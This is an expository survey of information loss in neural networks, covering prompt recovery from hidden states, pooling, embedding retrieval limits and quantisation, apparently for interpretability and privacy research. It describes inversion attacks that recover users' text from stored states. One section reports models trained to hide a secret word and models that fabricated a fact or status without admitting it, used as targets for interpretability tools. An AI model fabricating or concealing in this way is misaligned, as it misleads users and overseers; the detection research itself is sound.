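An injective map has an inverse, but injectivity alone doesn't provide a way to compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the input from the model's weights and the states at all positions in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. The second state depends only on the first two tokens, so the algorithm then finds the second token the same way, and so on to the end.

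In the worst case, SIPIT has to try the whole vocabulary at every position, which is about a million trials for a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 Small. In practice, it uses gradients to choose promising tokens first. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. About a tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so it did not depend on the text being predictable.

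Recovering a prompt from all of its states is much easier than recovering it from the last state alone, because each state is used to identify only one token. With only the last state, an exhaustive search for a 20-token prompt would have to consider about 10^94 possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower method that also uses the states at all positions. For each position, it adjusts a continuous vector until the model's state matches the observed one, then looks for real tokens near that vector. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. With up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%.

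The errors were mostly on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings lie close together. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably, and these are often the most sensitive parts of a text. Running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the states also reveals errors. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

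On the same 100 prompts, the more thorough setting recovered 96 and SIPIT recovered all 100. The states therefore contained enough information to identify every prompt, and the four failures came from the search method.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder task of reading text from a single last-token state. A small trained network converts the state into input for a second language model, which then writes its best guess at the original text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the system recovered roughly half the tokens. Another language model rated the output between 0.86 and 0.92 out of 1 for preserving the topic. The system's performance collapsed when it was trained on mismatched states and texts, so it was not just guessing from what Wikipedia articles usually look like.

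The recovered text was less accurate for longer passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, while the topic score fell more slowly. One passage was about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film and mentioned 18 films. The reconstruction had the right award and category but gave the 80th ceremony and 14 films. In exact arithmetic, the state would still determine the correct numbers, so this decoder's errors are not evidence that the model had erased them.

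### Image networks

Many image classifiers use ReLU, which the injectivity proof doesn't cover. Spiridonov and colleagues studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They measured how much of each layer's input a decoder could rebuild from that layer's output. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to each small patch of its input, and each filter produces one number per patch.

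Recoverability measures how well a linear decoder can rebuild a patch of a layer's input after the patch has passed through the layer's filters, normalization and activation function. The decoder was fitted on one patch from each of 40,000 images, and the score is the fraction of variance it explained on patches from 8,000 other images. Because the target is the layer's own input, a low score reflects what happens at that layer and not losses in earlier ones.

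In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from near 1.0 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. It fell only from 0.99 to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

Depth was a less consistent predictor than effective compression, which compares the variety in a layer's input with the number of outputs available to represent it. To calculate it, Spiridonov and colleagues count how many independent directions account for 98% of the variance among the patches and divide by the number of filters. When the result was below 1, recoverability was close to 1 at any depth. Four layers of ResNet50 show how much this matters. Each reduces a patch of 1,152 numbers to 128, but their recoverability differs widely:

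| ResNet50 layer (second convolution in each block of stage 2) | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Block 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Block 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Block 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Replacing each layer's filters with random ones and giving them the same patches shows how much of the loss came from training. The comparison covered the original nine networks and four more trained on smaller images. In ten of the 13, the trained filters preserved slightly less on average than the random ones. The average differences ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, so most of the recoverability depends on the layer's shape and the input it receives.

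Trained and random filters can differ little in recoverability because larger effects cancel out. Recoverability rose in 11 of the 13 networks when random filters were given the directions that trained filters respond to. It fell in all 13 when they were given the trained filters' relative strengths along those directions, and also in all 13 when they were made to output zero as often as the trained filters do. In ResNet50, these three changes had average effects of +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference between trained and random filters was −0.003.

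A layer can lose less than 90% of its input even when one patch scores 0.1, because neighboring patches overlap. With 3-by-3 filters that move one position at a time, most input positions contribute to nine outputs, so some of what is missing from one output may be present in the next. A high score can also be misleading. In the last layer of ResNet18, recoverability was 0.93 after training on 10 classes and 0.49 after training on 100. Random filters showed nearly the same average gap between the two versions, which suggests that the gap came from the layer's inputs. The network trained on 10 classes may have had less variety left to rebuild at that point.

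*Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) separates two quantities that a reconstruction score combines. The first is how much each pixel can vary while a layer's activation stays almost the same. The second is how uncertain the image is when a decoder rebuilds it from that activation. The two can differ because a network may ignore a pixel that a decoder can still fill in from its neighbors.

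The results for image and language models are compatible because they concern different properties. A network could give every image a different activation and still have a recoverability of 0.1.

### What "lossless" means to someone reading the network

The clearest practical consequence is for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text. The evidence supports this well when the states cover every position and an attacker has the model's weights. It is weaker for a single stored state, from which *Rep2Text* recovered only part of a short passage.

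An attacker may not need to reconstruct the text if they can pick it out of a list of candidates. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested whether adding random noise to a single hidden state prevents this. When the attacker knew what kind of noise to expect, none of the 1,536 noise settings achieved even moderate privacy while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate.

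Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. In exact arithmetic, the last-token state retains information about every fact that the prompt determines, including facts the model never worked out. For example, a large number in the prompt determines its own prime factors, so the state has all the Shannon information about them. We therefore can't infer from injectivity what a model has understood, and usable information is a better guide to what a reader could get from the state.

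Injectivity also doesn't reveal which parts of a state the model relies on, and these can be hard to guess. Bell identified the 128 directions in a middle-layer state to which the model's loss was most sensitive. In Mistral-7B, removing them changed the next-token distribution by only about 0.09 bits, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare distributions. Keeping only those directions changed it by 7 to 14 bits in Mistral-7B and two larger models. Bell estimated the directions in these models from just 200 examples, and a different sample would have given somewhat different ones. In the older GPT-2 models, by contrast, removing the 128 directions did more damage than keeping only them.

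## What does pooling discard?

A page of text produces hundreds of token activations, which search engines and interpretability researchers often pool into one vector. How much information this discards depends on the pooling rule and on whether the relevant detail appears in one activation or in all of them.

### Average, maximum and attention pooling

Average pooling, also called mean pooling, adds n vectors and divides by n. If each vector has d entries, this replaces nd numbers with d. Different sets of vectors can therefore have the same average. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to (0, 0), and so do (0, 1) and (0, −1). Averaging also discards the order of the vectors, unless the vectors themselves encode their positions.

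Maximum pooling keeps the largest value at each position across the vectors. It turns the horizontal pair into (1, 0) and the vertical pair into (0, 1), so it distinguishes them. But it turns two other pairs, (1, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 1) with (0, 0), into the same vector, (1, 1). The result doesn't show whether two high values occurred in the same vector, or how many vectors had them.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with more weight on vectors that match a query vector. A softmax of the dot products with the query can supply the weights, which are positive and add up to one. With the query (1, 0), the horizontal pair (1, 0) and (-1, 0) gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and pools to (0.76, 0). The vertical pair (0, 1) and (0, -1) gets equal weights and pools to (0, 0), as it would under a plain average. When a query strongly matches one position, the output can be almost identical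 to that position's vector, but it then contains almost nothing from the others.

As with last-token states, different real texts probably rarely produce exactly the same pooled vector. The practical questions are how close the vectors of different texts come and what a realistic decoder can still recover from them.

### How image networks lose position

Early image networks, such as the convolutional networks Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1998, used pooling layers to deliberately discard information about where a feature appears. For example, a filter that detects ears might produce (0, 0, 1, 0) across four locations in one photograph and (1, 0, 0, 0) in another. Both average to 0.25, which shows that there is an ear but not where it is. This suits a classifier, because the label "cat" applies wherever the cat is in the photograph.

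Networks also learn to pool during training, as Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) showed in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*. When they trained a VGG11 network on small photographs, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother. A filter with equal weights averages its patch, so these layers had moved toward average pooling. The networks also combined filters that respond to distorted versions of the same pattern, which discards the differences between those versions. Networks that were less sensitive to small distortions, relative to random noise, tended to make fewer errors, so most of the lost detail was unnecessary for the task.

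### Averaging tokens into a text embedding

A text embedding represents a whole text as a single vector, so that a computer can compare texts by comparing their vectors. Many embedding models produce this vector by averaging their token vectors. Developers usually build these models by fine-tuning a pretrained language model contrastively, which means training it to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart.

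Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often averaging hides a difference between two texts. Their score for second-order collapse is

SOCM = (1 − d_μ) d_Σ.

Here d_μ is a quarter of the squared distance between the two averages, after scaling each to length 1. d_Σ compares the two covariance matrices, which record how far and in which directions the token vectors spread around their average. Both terms range from 0 to 1, and the score is high only when the averages are similar and the spreads differ. To apply the score to the two pairs above, we can add a third entry of 1 to every vector, which gives both averages length 1. The averages are then identical, so d_μ is 0. The spreads point in different directions, so d_Σ and the score are both 0.5.

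They computed the score for 499,500 pairs of texts from Wikipedia, using four pretrained models and eight encoders fine-tuned from them:

| Pretrained model | Average score | Fine-tuned encoders and their average scores |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
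| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Seven of the eight encoders scored lower than the model they came from. Hara and colleagues explain that in a fine-tuned encoder, the token vectors within a text lie close to their average, so averaging has little spread to discard. Attention tends to draw the vectors together because it mixes information from all the tokens, and it narrowed their spread at every layer in both BERT and GTE-base. But each layer also adds its input back to the output of attention, and in GTE-base's final layer the spread of that input was much smaller relative to the result. Contrastive training may encourage this because it scores only the average, but the reason is still uncertain.

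A low score shows that little was left to lose at the pooling step, but the encoder may already have discarded details of the text before then. An encoder that gave every token in a text the same vector would score exactly 0, however much it had discarded. The texts were paired at random, so most pairs were probably unrelated, and two texts that differ in only one name or number would be a harder test. Across the 12 models, lower scores correlated with better results on a benchmark of 41 tasks (a rank correlation of −0.68). But four of the 12 had no contrastive fine-tuning, and that training could have improved both measures separately in the other eight.

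A less favorable account of pooling comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, who treat a long text as an average of k sentence vectors of length 1. If C_pair is the average cosine distance between the sentences (one minus the cosine of the angle between them), then their average distance from the pooled vector is

C_mean = 1 − √(1 − C_pair (k − 1)/k).

If ten sentence vectors are an average of 0.2 apart, they are only 0.09 from their pooled vector. If they are at right angles to each other, that distance is 0.68, and the pooled vector doesn't closely resemble any of them. Real encoders process the whole text at once instead of averaging finished sentence vectors. Still, the relationship roughly held when Gao and colleagues tested one encoder on groups of ten sentences (a rank correlation of 0.88).

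They also prove that mixing each vector in a collection with randomly chosen others draws the collection together. Measured by dot products, the proven reduction in average distance is tiny, at most 1/n of the original for n vectors. The reduction is larger for cosine distance, because averages of varied vectors are shorter and the cosine corrects for length. For example, if two nine-sentence texts have no sentence in common and every pair of sentences, within or between the texts, has a cosine of 0.3, the two pooled vectors have a cosine of 0.79.

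The two papers don't conflict. Hara and colleagues average the tokens of a text, and the examples they print are single sentences, while Gao and colleagues focus on long texts that change subject. Both find that averaging does little harm when the vectors are already similar. Gao and colleagues add that closely packed embeddings aren't necessarily a problem, since three popular models with very different average distances perform about equally well. However, a low collapse score doesn't rule out dilution in a long text. Attention could mix several subjects into every token vector, so that averaging loses little spread but the pooled vector still represents each subject poorly.

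### What one vector per document can retrieve

Many search systems store one vector per document, turn each query into a vector, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a limit on such systems that applies however the vectors were made. Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores all k at least 2γ higher than any other document, and that all vectors have length 1. Queries for different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives

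number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the vectors need at least 12 entries to return every possible pair, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 entries.

To test real models, they built a data set called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?", each with exactly two correct profiles. The correct profiles all come from a group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles. Recall is the share of correct profiles that appear among the top results:

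| System | Recall in the top 100 of 50,000 | Recall in the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (best single-vector model) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the 46 profiles and all the queries together, answered every query correctly, so the task is easy for a system that can read the text. BM25 does well because the queries repeat words from the profiles, and its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced those words.

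Weller and colleagues blamed the limited number of entries, but later work disputes this. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal et al., 2026) points out that in exact arithmetic, five entries are enough for any task with two correct documents per query. That argument alone isn't decisive, because the known construction guarantees only a tiny gap between the scores of correct and incorrect documents, about 10⁻²⁰ for a collection of this size. But *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler et al., 2026) proves that the gap can be within a constant factor of the best possible when the number of entries is proportional to k log(n/k). This number grows so slowly with the size of the collection that it is unlikely to be the obstacle on LIMIT.

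Dilution is a better explanation. Each LIMIT profile lists 48 things that a person likes. If the 48 attribute vectors are at right angles to each other and a profile's vector is their average, scaled to length 1, its dot product with any one of them is 1/√48, or about 0.14. With random vectors of 1,024 entries, the highest score among 50,000 irrelevant profiles would be about 0.13 by chance, so the correct profiles would barely stand out. In a similar toy model, S and colleagues find that the risk of an irrelevant document outscoring a relevant one rises much faster with document length for single-vector models than for multi-vector ones. A multi-vector model such as ColBERT keeps a vector for every token and matches each query token to the most similar document token, so the other 47 items interfere much less.

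Training on similar examples helps, but estimates of how much vary widely. Weller and colleagues reached a top-10 recall of only 2.8%, while S and colleagues raised it from about 1% to 40% for single vectors and from 40% to 98% for multiple vectors. But the training also reduced their single-vector model's recall on a standard benchmark of ordinary search by more than 40%, compared with about 1% for the multi-vector model.

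In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze the document vectors and, instead of encoding each query with a model, searched directly for a vector that would rank the correct documents first. This gave a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of 20 data sets, including LIMIT. Trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model learned the training queries perfectly but had a recall of 6.8% on new ones, compared with 99.8% for a multi-vector model.

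The direct search shows that the positions of the document vectors don't prevent good retrieval. But because the search uses the correct answers, it doesn't show that a profile's vector records whether that person likes quokkas. Random vectors with 768 entries would also pass on LIMIT, because the sum of any two has a dot product of about 1 with each of them and a much smaller one with the rest. The poor scores on new queries could therefore mean that the document vectors lack the attribute, or that they contain it in a form the query encoder hasn't learned to use. Wikum and colleagues prove that the second problem can arise even when a small network would answer every query perfectly, though only for an artificial task and for learners that receive averages of the training data rather than individual examples.

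In at least some models, local detail survives until the last step. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026) improved retrieval without further training by matching, one by one, the token states that single-vector models normally leave unused. Keeping all the token vectors takes more storage, and *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether a single vector with the same total number of entries could do as well. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for some constructed tasks it can't, because a single vector would need exponentially many entries where a multi-vector representation needs only polynomially many.

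### When averaging hides a signal and when it reveals one

Averaging can also make a feature easier to detect. Suppose a feature adds an amount a to some measurement at r of the w positions in a window, and that each position also has independent noise with standard deviation σ. After averaging, the signal is ar/w. The noise partly cancels, and its standard deviation falls to σ/√w. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

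(ar/w) / (σ/√w) = ar / (σ√w).

If the feature is present at only one position, r is 1 and the ratio falls as 1/√w. If it is present at every position, r equals w and the ratio rises as √w. A feature that fills a span of L positions combines the two cases. As a window inside the span widens, the ratio rises until w = L, then falls as the window takes in positions without the feature. With a equal to σ, the ratios are:

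| Window width w | Feature at one position | Feature across 16 positions | Feature at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 | 8 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 | 16 |

The noise in neighboring activations is usually somewhat correlated. If the noise at any two positions has a correlation of 0.1, averaging cannot reduce it below about a third of its original size. The ratio then levels off near 3.2 for a feature present at every position and eventually falls as 1/w for a feature present at only one.

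Maximum pooling favors rare, strong features. The largest of 256 independent noise values is typically about 2.8σ, so a single value of 10σ stands out after maximum pooling, whereas averaging reduces its signal-to-noise ratio to about 0.6.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) observed both effects of averaging. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description. Running one on every token of a long transcript takes a lot of compute, so they averaged the activations in windows of different widths and generated one description of each average.

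One test used versions of the language model Qwen3-8B trained to keep a secret word. Descriptions from the start of the model's reply mentioned the word far more often than descriptions from anywhere else, and widening the window made descriptions reveal the word less often. In another test, the model faced clerical tasks it could not complete and invented a fact or status without admitting it. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the fabrication. Detection improved as the window widened, then declined once the window became longer than the passage.

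These results match the shapes the formula predicts for a feature at one position and a feature across a span. But they measure what a decoder wrote, not the signal itself, and the fabrication scores varied a lot between training runs. The decoder was also trained on single activations, so wide averages were unlike its training data. When Bazzani and Mossing included averages in a quarter of the training examples, the new decoder recovered the secret word more often from wide windows. Some of the apparent loss therefore came from the original decoder, which failed to use information that the averages still contained.

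### Averaging a whole turn of conversation

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applies averaging to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A standard sparse autoencoder describes each token separately, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features. Der et al. instead averaged the activations over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained an autoencoder on the averages. This autoencoder describes a turn of any length with about 128 features.

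Averaging has been compared to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation in a signal and removes fast variation. Topic and tone tend to persist through a turn, while information about the current word changes from token to token. In one example, an assistant wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about digits. The per-token features covered digits and numerical reasoning but did not indicate that the answer was wrong.

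Comparing per-token features with turn-averaged ones on 2,000 turns also required pooling the per-token features, either by summing each feature's activity or by taking its maximum. A language model then tried to pick the right turn from ten candidates using only the feature descriptions. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with maximum-pooled features, 87.0% with summed features and 73.9% with turn-averaged features. But when it judged which list described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features to the maximum-pooled ones 79.7% of the time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives similar figures and labels the work as preliminary.

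The completeness test somewhat favors general features, because the judge compared each list with a summary of the turn's content, style and purpose. The identification test favors distinctive words. An auditor checking whether a reply was hostile would probably do better with the turn-averaged features, while the per-token features would probably be better for finding a leaked password.

Der and colleagues also trained a nested autoencoder, in which half of the dictionary learns to rebuild the turn's average and the whole dictionary learns to rebuild each token. It reconstructed both nearly as well as the two specialized models did. Its squared error, as a share of the activations' average squared length, was 0.116 for turn averages, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged model, and 0.167 for single tokens, compared with 0.162 for the per-token model. But the judge rated its feature lists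 less complete than either specialized model's.

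## What does quantisation discard?

Quantisation rounds numbers to a limited set of permitted values. Unlike pooling, it keeps every entry of a vector but makes each one less precise. Developers use it mainly to save memory. For example, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding error is easy to calculate, but its effect on a model is harder to predict, because errors of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.

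### The size of the rounding error

The simplest method uses evenly spaced values. With a step of Δ = 0.25, the numbers 0.12, −0.47, 0.83 and 0.55 become 0, −0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.0061. If the original numbers fall evenly within each step, the error e is equally likely to lie anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and its average square is

(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12,

which is 0.0052 here. Each extra bit doubles the number of permitted values. Over the same range, this halves the step and cuts the squared error to a quarter.

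Real weights follow this rule closely. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) reports that rounding the weights of the language model Gemma-2-2B gave a mean squared error of 4.51 millionths at 4 bits, 0.99 millionths at 5 and 0.23 millionths at 6. The error falls slightly more than fourfold from 4 to 5 bits because the permitted values are symmetric around zero. There are 7 on each side at 4 bits and 15 at 5, so the step shrinks by slightly more than half.

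Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest error that any method could achieve. For normally distributed numbers with variance σ², the limit at R bits per number is

D = σ² · 2^(−2R),

which also falls fourfold with each bit. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, describe a practical method whose error is never more than about 2.7 times a limit of this form. The table compares their figures with the limit and with the best evenly spaced values, for a variance of 1:

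| Bits per number | Theoretical limit | TurboQuant | Best even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.36 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

A factor of 2.7 corresponds to about 0.7 bits per number. Closing the gap would require encoding many numbers together, as with the coin flips earlier. At 4 bits, even simple rounding preserves about 99% of the variance of normally distributed numbers.

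### Why outliers waste levels

Real activations are often far from normally distributed. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the vectors entering every linear layer, where a language model multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights. At 4 bits, the basic method rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a step, which is the vector's largest absolute value divided by 7. If a vector contains 0.3, 0.6, −1.1, 2 and 35, the step is 5 and everything except the 35 becomes zero. Without the 35, the step would be 0.29 and the other four numbers would be rounded with only small errors.

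A vector's crest factor, c, is the ratio of its largest absolute value to its root-mean-square value. Putting the step into Δ²/12 gives a squared error of c²/588, as a share of the vector's mean square. A normally distributed vector of the usual width has a crest factor of about 3.8, which gives an error of 2.5%. But in the five models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured, the spikiest layer inputs had average crest factors of 27 to 47. The formula no longer applies at these values, where it would give an error larger than the signal, because most entries fall within half a step of zero. At 4 bits, 93–98% of the entries in these inputs became zero, and the zeroed entries had accounted for 19–31% of the squared length.

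One remedy is to give each small group of numbers its own step, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Another is to clip the few biggest values, which gives them a large error but allows a smaller step. In Llama-3.2-3B, choosing a good clipping point reduced the drop in accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answered from memory, from 11.6 percentage points to 5.9.

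A third remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding it and reverse the rotation afterwards. For example, a suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). A rotation is reversible and preserves lengths, so it loses no information by itself, but it changes what the rounding discards. After a full rotation, rounding turned only about a fifth of the entries into zero, and those entries held about 0.5% of the squared length.

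Rotating the vector one part at a time may not be enough. One layer input in Qwen3-4B has 9,728 entries, a width that a standard rotation program can't handle. Rotating it in 19 separate blocks left a crest factor of 7.0. A full-width rotation reduced this to about 3.9 and cut the loss on TriviaQA from 11.2 points to 6.0.

### Codebooks

The permitted values don't have to be evenly spaced. They can come from a codebook, which is a list of values chosen to suit the data. *PolyKV* (2026) gives the best eight values for normally distributed numbers as ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152. These are closer together near zero, where most of the numbers are.

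A vector codebook lists whole vectors, and the system replaces each group of numbers with the index of the nearest one. A codebook of 256 vectors for groups of eight numbers therefore uses 1 bit per number. This method can exploit patterns among the eight numbers, but the system usually has to learn the codebook from data. TurboQuant avoids this learning step by randomly rotating the vector. In high dimensions, the rotation makes each coordinate roughly normally distributed whatever the original vector was, so one precomputed list of values works for every coordinate.

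The best codebook also depends on what the vectors are for. In a codebook that minimizes squared error, each value is the average of the numbers it replaces. Rounding to these averages shrinks the vector, and after a random rotation it multiplies dot products by 1 − D on average, which is 0.64 at 1 bit and 0.99 at 4 bits. For applications that need unbiased dot products, Zandieh and colleagues take one bit from the codebook and use it to store a rough record of the remaining error. This removes the bias but increases the squared error in the vector itself.

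### Rounded weights and rounded states

Rounding a weight changes the function a network computes, but the new function may still give every input a distinct output. For example, multiplying by 0.31 and multiplying by 0.3 are both injective. Rounding an activation, however, merges states directly, as when 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3.

The injectivity theorem doesn't cover rounded weights, because their possible values form a grid with zero volume, so Nikolaou and colleagues tested several models with weights rounded to 8 and 4 bits. They found no collisions. Their SIPIT algorithm also recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts exactly from the hidden states of 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Quantising the weights therefore offers little privacy to users whose hidden states leak.

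Nikolaou and colleagues also state that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but their figures don't support this. The paper gives two full-precision minima for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.62 and 1.27. The 4-bit distance is only 1.8 times the larger one, which appears alongside the quantised results. Even a doubling would not prove that the states had become easier to distinguish, because quantisation could have made all the vectors longer.

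von Strauss instead left the weights alone and rounded the last-token states after running the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit rounding caused no collisions and 4-bit rounding produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. A simple condition guarantees safety. Each of a state's d entries moves by at most Δ/2, so the whole state moves by at most √d · Δ/2. This has to stay below half the separation margin m, so a step of

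Δ < m/√d

is enough to prevent collisions. With 4,096 entries, the step must be less than 1/64 of the margin. This held at 8 bits but failed in the deeper layers at 4 bits, where the collisions occurred.

Each 4-bit state could hold 16,384 bits, and 17 are enough to tell 100,000 prompts apart, so the collisions were not caused by a lack of capacity. Von Strauss used a single quantisation step for each layer, set by the largest entry in any prompt's state, so one outlier could have caused most entries to round to zero. Rotating the states or using separate steps would probably have prevented many of the collisions.

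A model that rounds its activations as it runs passes the rounded values to the next layer. Two prompts whose activations round to the same values at the last token may still diverge in later layers, because attention can bring in differences from earlier positions. But if the rounded values match at every position, no later layer can distinguish the prompts.

### What language models lose

Developers usually judge a quantised language model by its perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared perplexity with accuracy on two sets of factual questions, after rounding activations to 4 bits with full rotation and tuned clipping:

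| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy | NQ-Open accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 | 56.2% → 50.3% | 21.5% → 18.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 | 35.5% → 29.6% | 14.4% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 → 8.67 | 47.3% → 41.1% | 22.4% → 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 | 53.4% → 45.9% | 18.0% → 16.0% |

Perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy fell by 10–23% of its original value. When a short passage contained the answer, scores fell by no more than 6%. Perplexity was still useful for ranking methods, because in 33 of 34 comparisons within a model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more factual accuracy.

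Most of the lost facts were obscure. After rounding, each model could no longer answer 43–51% of the questions that it alone of the four had been able to answer. Of the questions all four had been able to answer, three models now failed 6–9% and Qwen3-1.7B failed 19%. The models' confidence in their answers didn't explain the difference. Perplexity gives little weight to these failures because common patterns dominate ordinary text, just as an average loss in bits can hide the loss of a rare category.

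The pattern of rounding errors matters as well as their size. In a separate experiment, Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations at one point in each model to 3 bits without rotation. The models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence. They kept 68% with random noise of the same size instead, and 70% when each rounding error kept its size but had a random sign. The damage therefore came from the pattern of the errors, which moved many small values toward zero at once.

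After rotation, the rounding error behaved more like noise on this copying task, but not on factual questions. Rounding Llama-3.2-3B's activations without clipping made it miss 227 of the 777 questions it had previously answered correctly, while adding noise of the same total power made it miss 506. Perplexity was nearly the same, at 8.84 with rounding and 8.94 with noise.

Quantising only the weights often does less harm. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested factual recall in Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models after quantising them with several common methods. Recall was comparable to the original models' at 8 bits but fell consistently at 4 bits, where the smaller Qwen model lost more than the larger one. On questions that combine two facts, quantisation mainly impaired the first step. For example, a model asked where a film's director was born might fail to recall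 who the director was.

A model can also compensate for some of the damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, applied deliberately crude 4-bit rounding to ten attention heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve a name from earlier in the prompt. The heads' direct contribution to the correct answer's lead over a wrong one fell by 1.70 logits (the raw scores that become probabilities), but the total lead fell by only 0.54. One reason is that other heads, which normally suppress the retrieved name, did so less when its signal weakened.

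Larger models compensated less when Gupta and colleagues switched off retrieval heads. After they switched off enough heads to remove 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M made up the whole loss, while Pythia-12B still lost 0.38. This can be consistent with the finding that smaller models lose more facts, because a larger model might suffer less damage from the same rounding and still repair a smaller share of it.

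### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers because gains and losses cancel out. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

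In the most extreme case in a separate experiment, two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3% and 73.7% on mathematics problems, but the first was right and the second wrong on 9.1% of the problems, and the reverse was true on 8.5%. Singh calculates that, with that much disagreement, a test would need 2,730 questions to have a good chance of showing that the two accuracies are within two points of each other.

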